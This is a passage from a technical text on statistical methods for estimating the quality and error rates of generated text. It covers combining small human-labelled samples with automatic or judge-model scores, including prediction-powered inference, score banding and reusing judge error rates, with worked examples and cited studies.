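The estimate is 100 errors, or 10%. Simply dividing the 32 errors by the 140 texts read would give 23%. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of texts, $S$ is the set that people read, $y_i$ is 1 if text $i$ is faulty and 0 if it isn't, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that text $i$ is selected. The estimate is unstable when some of these chances are very small. In the example, one more error among the 40 texts would raise the estimate from 10% to 12%.

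The method fails if a text has no chance of selection, because no text that people read can represent it. Had the reviewers read only doubtful texts, the formula would have counted the other 800 as error-free and given an estimate of 6%. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe software for such estimates that can sample more heavily where a judge model is unsure. The software requires every uncertainty score to be above zero so that every text has some chance of selection. Reweighting WANLI's labels can't show what the discarded half of its candidates contains, because those candidates had no chance of selection.

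### Correcting the average score

Chaganty and colleagues used automatic scores in another way. They wanted the average human rating of everything a system writes, without having people rate it all. This average equals the average automatic score plus the average difference between the human rating and the score. The first part requires no human work, because a program can score every text. For the second, people rate a random sample:

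$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}(y_i-g_i)$$

Here $g_i$ is the automatic score of text $i$, $y_i$ is its human rating and $n$ is the number of texts in the sample $S$. Suppose the scores of 10,000 summaries average 0.80. In a random sample of 200, the human ratings average 0.65 and the scores 0.78. The ratings are on average 0.13 lower than the scores, so the estimate for the whole batch is 0.80 − 0.13 = 0.67. The ratings alone would give 0.65. The estimate is higher because the sample's average score is 0.02 below the batch's, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than the whole batch.

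A score that is too generous doesn't bias the result, because its generosity raises the first part and lowers the second by the same amount on average. A score unrelated to the ratings would still add noise. The estimator therefore multiplies the score by a factor $\alpha$:

$$\hat\mu_\alpha=\bar y_S-\alpha(\bar g_S-\bar g)$$

where $\bar y_S$ and $\bar g_S$ are the sample averages and $\bar g$ is the average score of all the texts. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives the first formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the score. If the scored pool is much larger than the sample, the variance of the estimate is

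$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_y^2-2\alpha\,\mathrm{Cov}(y,g)+\alpha^2\sigma_g^2\right)$$

This is smallest when $\alpha=\mathrm{Cov}(y,g)/\sigma_g^2$, where it equals $\sigma_y^2(1-\rho^2)/n$, with $\rho$ the correlation between ratings and scores. For the same precision, the number of human labels therefore shrinks by the factor $1-\rho^2$:

| Correlation | Labels saved | Labels needed instead of 1,000 |
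|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 910 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 750 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 360 |

Halving the human rating work requires a correlation of about 0.71, which few of the scores in earlier sections reached on single texts. The saving is also smaller if the pool isn't much larger than the sample. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that the saving is $\rho^2$ times the share of the scored texts that people did not rate. If people rate 500 of 1,500 texts, a third of the saving is lost.

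Rare faults reduce the saving further, even if the score ranks texts equally well. Suppose a score has an AUC of 0.8 and bell-shaped distributions for sound and faulty texts. If half the texts are faulty, its correlation with the human verdict is about 0.51, and it saves 26% of the labels. If 5% are faulty, the correlation falls to about 0.25 and the saving to 6%.

### What it saved on summaries and answers

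In practice, Chaganty and colleagues needed 7% to 13% fewer human judgements. The saving was small largely because the automated scores correlated weakly with the human judgements. For one question-answering system, ROUGE had a correlation of only 0.31 with the human verdicts, and across all systems it scored 815 of the 1,100 correct answers below 0.5. A different formula would not have helped much, because Chaganty and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator based only on this correlation and the amount of variation in the ratings has a lower worst-case variance than theirs.

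Noise in the human ratings was the other limit. Two people often rate the same summary differently, and a score can't predict which of them will be asked. If $\gamma$ is the variance from such disagreement divided by the variance in quality between texts, the saving becomes

$$\frac{\rho^2}{1+\gamma}$$

where $\rho$ is now the correlation with the average opinion of many raters. (A team that measures the correlation with single ratings can keep using the simple rule, because the noise has already lowered that correlation.) The published values of $\gamma$ give these savings:

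| What people judged | $\gamma$ | Saving with a perfect score | Saving with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 1.23 | 45% | 11% |
| Redundancy | 0.61 | 62% | 16% |
| Overall quality | 1.00 | 50% | 12.5% |
| Edits needed | 0.36 | 74% | 18% |
| Correctness of an answer | 0.95 | 51% | 13% |

Even a score that matched average opinion perfectly would save only about half the work for most of these questions. Chaganty and colleagues estimate more optimistically that a perfect score would make each judgement worth 2.38 to 7.25 ordinary ones. The top of that range is well above the 3.8 that their formula gives even for edits, probably because they approximated a perfect score with the average of each text's two or three ratings, which included the rating it was meant to predict.

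They recommend having people correct a summary instead of rating it, because the number of edits was much less noisy than the ratings. But corrections cost about $0.40 per summary and ratings about $0.15. At those prices, corrections cost around 80% more than ratings for the same precision relative to the spread in quality. They may still be worth the money if the number of edits measures something more useful than a rating from 1 to 3.

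Collecting several ratings per text is also inefficient if the team only wants an average. When $\gamma$ is 1, three ratings for each of 100 texts give twice the variance of single ratings for 300 texts. Repeated ratings are more useful for deciding what is wrong with a particular text. They can also reveal real differences of opinion. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* points out that these differences aren't necessarily noise that a better procedure could remove.

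### Judge models and prediction-powered inference

Since 2023, statisticians have developed the same idea into a general method called prediction-powered inference, which combines a small labelled sample with predictions for a large pool to produce confidence intervals. The predictions can come from any model, including a judge model. A poor judge widens the interval but doesn't invalidate it, provided the labelled sample is random and large enough.

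The share of human labels saved still equals the squared correlation between the automatic and human judgments. In *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025) estimated how often people prefer one language model's replies to another's. Automatic judges saved up to 12.2% of the human labels without further training and up to 24.8% after further training on human preferences, which correspond to correlations of about 0.35 and 0.50.

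Merad and colleagues used a more accurate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to label 568 conversations with AI assistants as safe or risky. The judge labelled 65.5% risky, compared with 52.5% in the existing expert labels. In repeated simulations with only 100 expert labels, the corrected estimates were as precise as estimates from 143 to 157 expert labels without the judge, so 30% to 36% fewer expert labels were needed. The judge's correlation with the experts was 0.59. At that correlation, the formula predicts precision equivalent to 153 expert labels, or 140 after allowing for the small pool of conversations. Intervals based on the judge alone were narrower but missed the true rate far too often.

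Comparing two systems is harder than estimating the quality of one, because the score has to predict the difference between two outputs for the same input. On six sets of translations, Gao and colleagues found average correlations of 0.17 to 0.25 for these differences, compared with 0.27 to 0.43 for single translations. A typical metric would therefore save only around 3% to 6% of the human ratings, although the best metrics would save more. Without any human ratings, nominal 95% intervals based on GEMBA, a language-model judge, contained the true difference only about 30% of the time.

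The standard significance test for the corrected estimate can also be unreliable with very small samples. In simulations with 20 human labels, it found a nonexistent difference up to 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random, kept this rate close to 5%.

### Sampling within score bands

A team can get most of the benefit without a correction. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted texts into ten bands by score, had people label a random sample of the same share of each band, and weighted each band's average by the band's size. This prevents a sample from containing too many high-scoring or low-scoring texts by chance. On three datasets of human preferences, ignoring the scores gave a squared error 7% to 62% higher than banding did. After banding, even the best linear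 correction within each band could reduce the squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

They also tried moving labels towards the bands where the judge's scores looked least certain. Across 19 question-answering systems, the effect on squared error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. For the system with the largest increase, scores in the top band were close to 1, but the cited evidence supported only 77% of that band's answers. Because the scores looked certain, the rule cut the band's labels from 25 to 5. Reviewing the same share of every band is safer because it doesn't assume that confident scores are right.

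Moving the labels made the estimates more accurate for 13 of the 19 systems, but the estimates identified the best system less often, 97.2% of the time instead of 99.1%. As with the selectors for translation contests, the team has to choose a sample that suits the question it wants to answer.

### Reusing an old correction

To reduce human review, a team may want to measure a judge's error rates once and use them to correct its results on later batches. Suppose the judge flags 80% of wrong labels and 10% of correct ones. If it flags 17% of a new batch, the estimated error rate of that batch is $(0.17-0.10)/(0.80-0.10)$, or 10%. But if the new batch comes from a different generator, and the judge still flags 80% of wrong labels but now flags 15% of correct ones, the true rate is about 3%.

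Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of instability in practice. The denominator in the calculation, Youden's J, is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The smaller J is, the more the division magnifies any mismatch. A Gemma judge had a J of 0.18 on one model's answers to biology questions and 0.53 on another's. In one comparison of the two models, applying the same correction to both gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Each new generator therefore needs some fresh human labels, at least until the team has checked that the judge makes mistakes at similar rates.

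### Faults that remain after the correction

A corrected average doesn't identify the faulty texts. If an audit shows that about 6% of 8,000 accepted texts have wrong labels, that is roughly 500 texts, but the team has found only those in the sample. It can use the estimate to decide whether to read more, change the generator or discard the batch, but it still has to find the wrong labels to repair them. An average can also hide a small group of texts that are nearly all wrong, such as those from one faulty kind of edit, unless the audit includes enough texts from that group.

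Any mistake that the reviewers make consistently also carries over into the corrected estimate. If the crowd workers in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues had audited assertive texts, they would have greatly underestimated the error rate. More readings would have narrowed the interval around their estimate without correcting it.

To detect such mistakes, someone more reliable has to recheck a random sample of the reviewers' verdicts. After workers judged more than a quarter of the reference answers incorrect, Chaganty and colleagues inspected 30 of the rejected answers and found that about 95% were wrong. This is good evidence that the workers rarely rejected sound answers. To find out how many wrong answers the workers accepted, they would also have had to check a sample of the answers marked correct.
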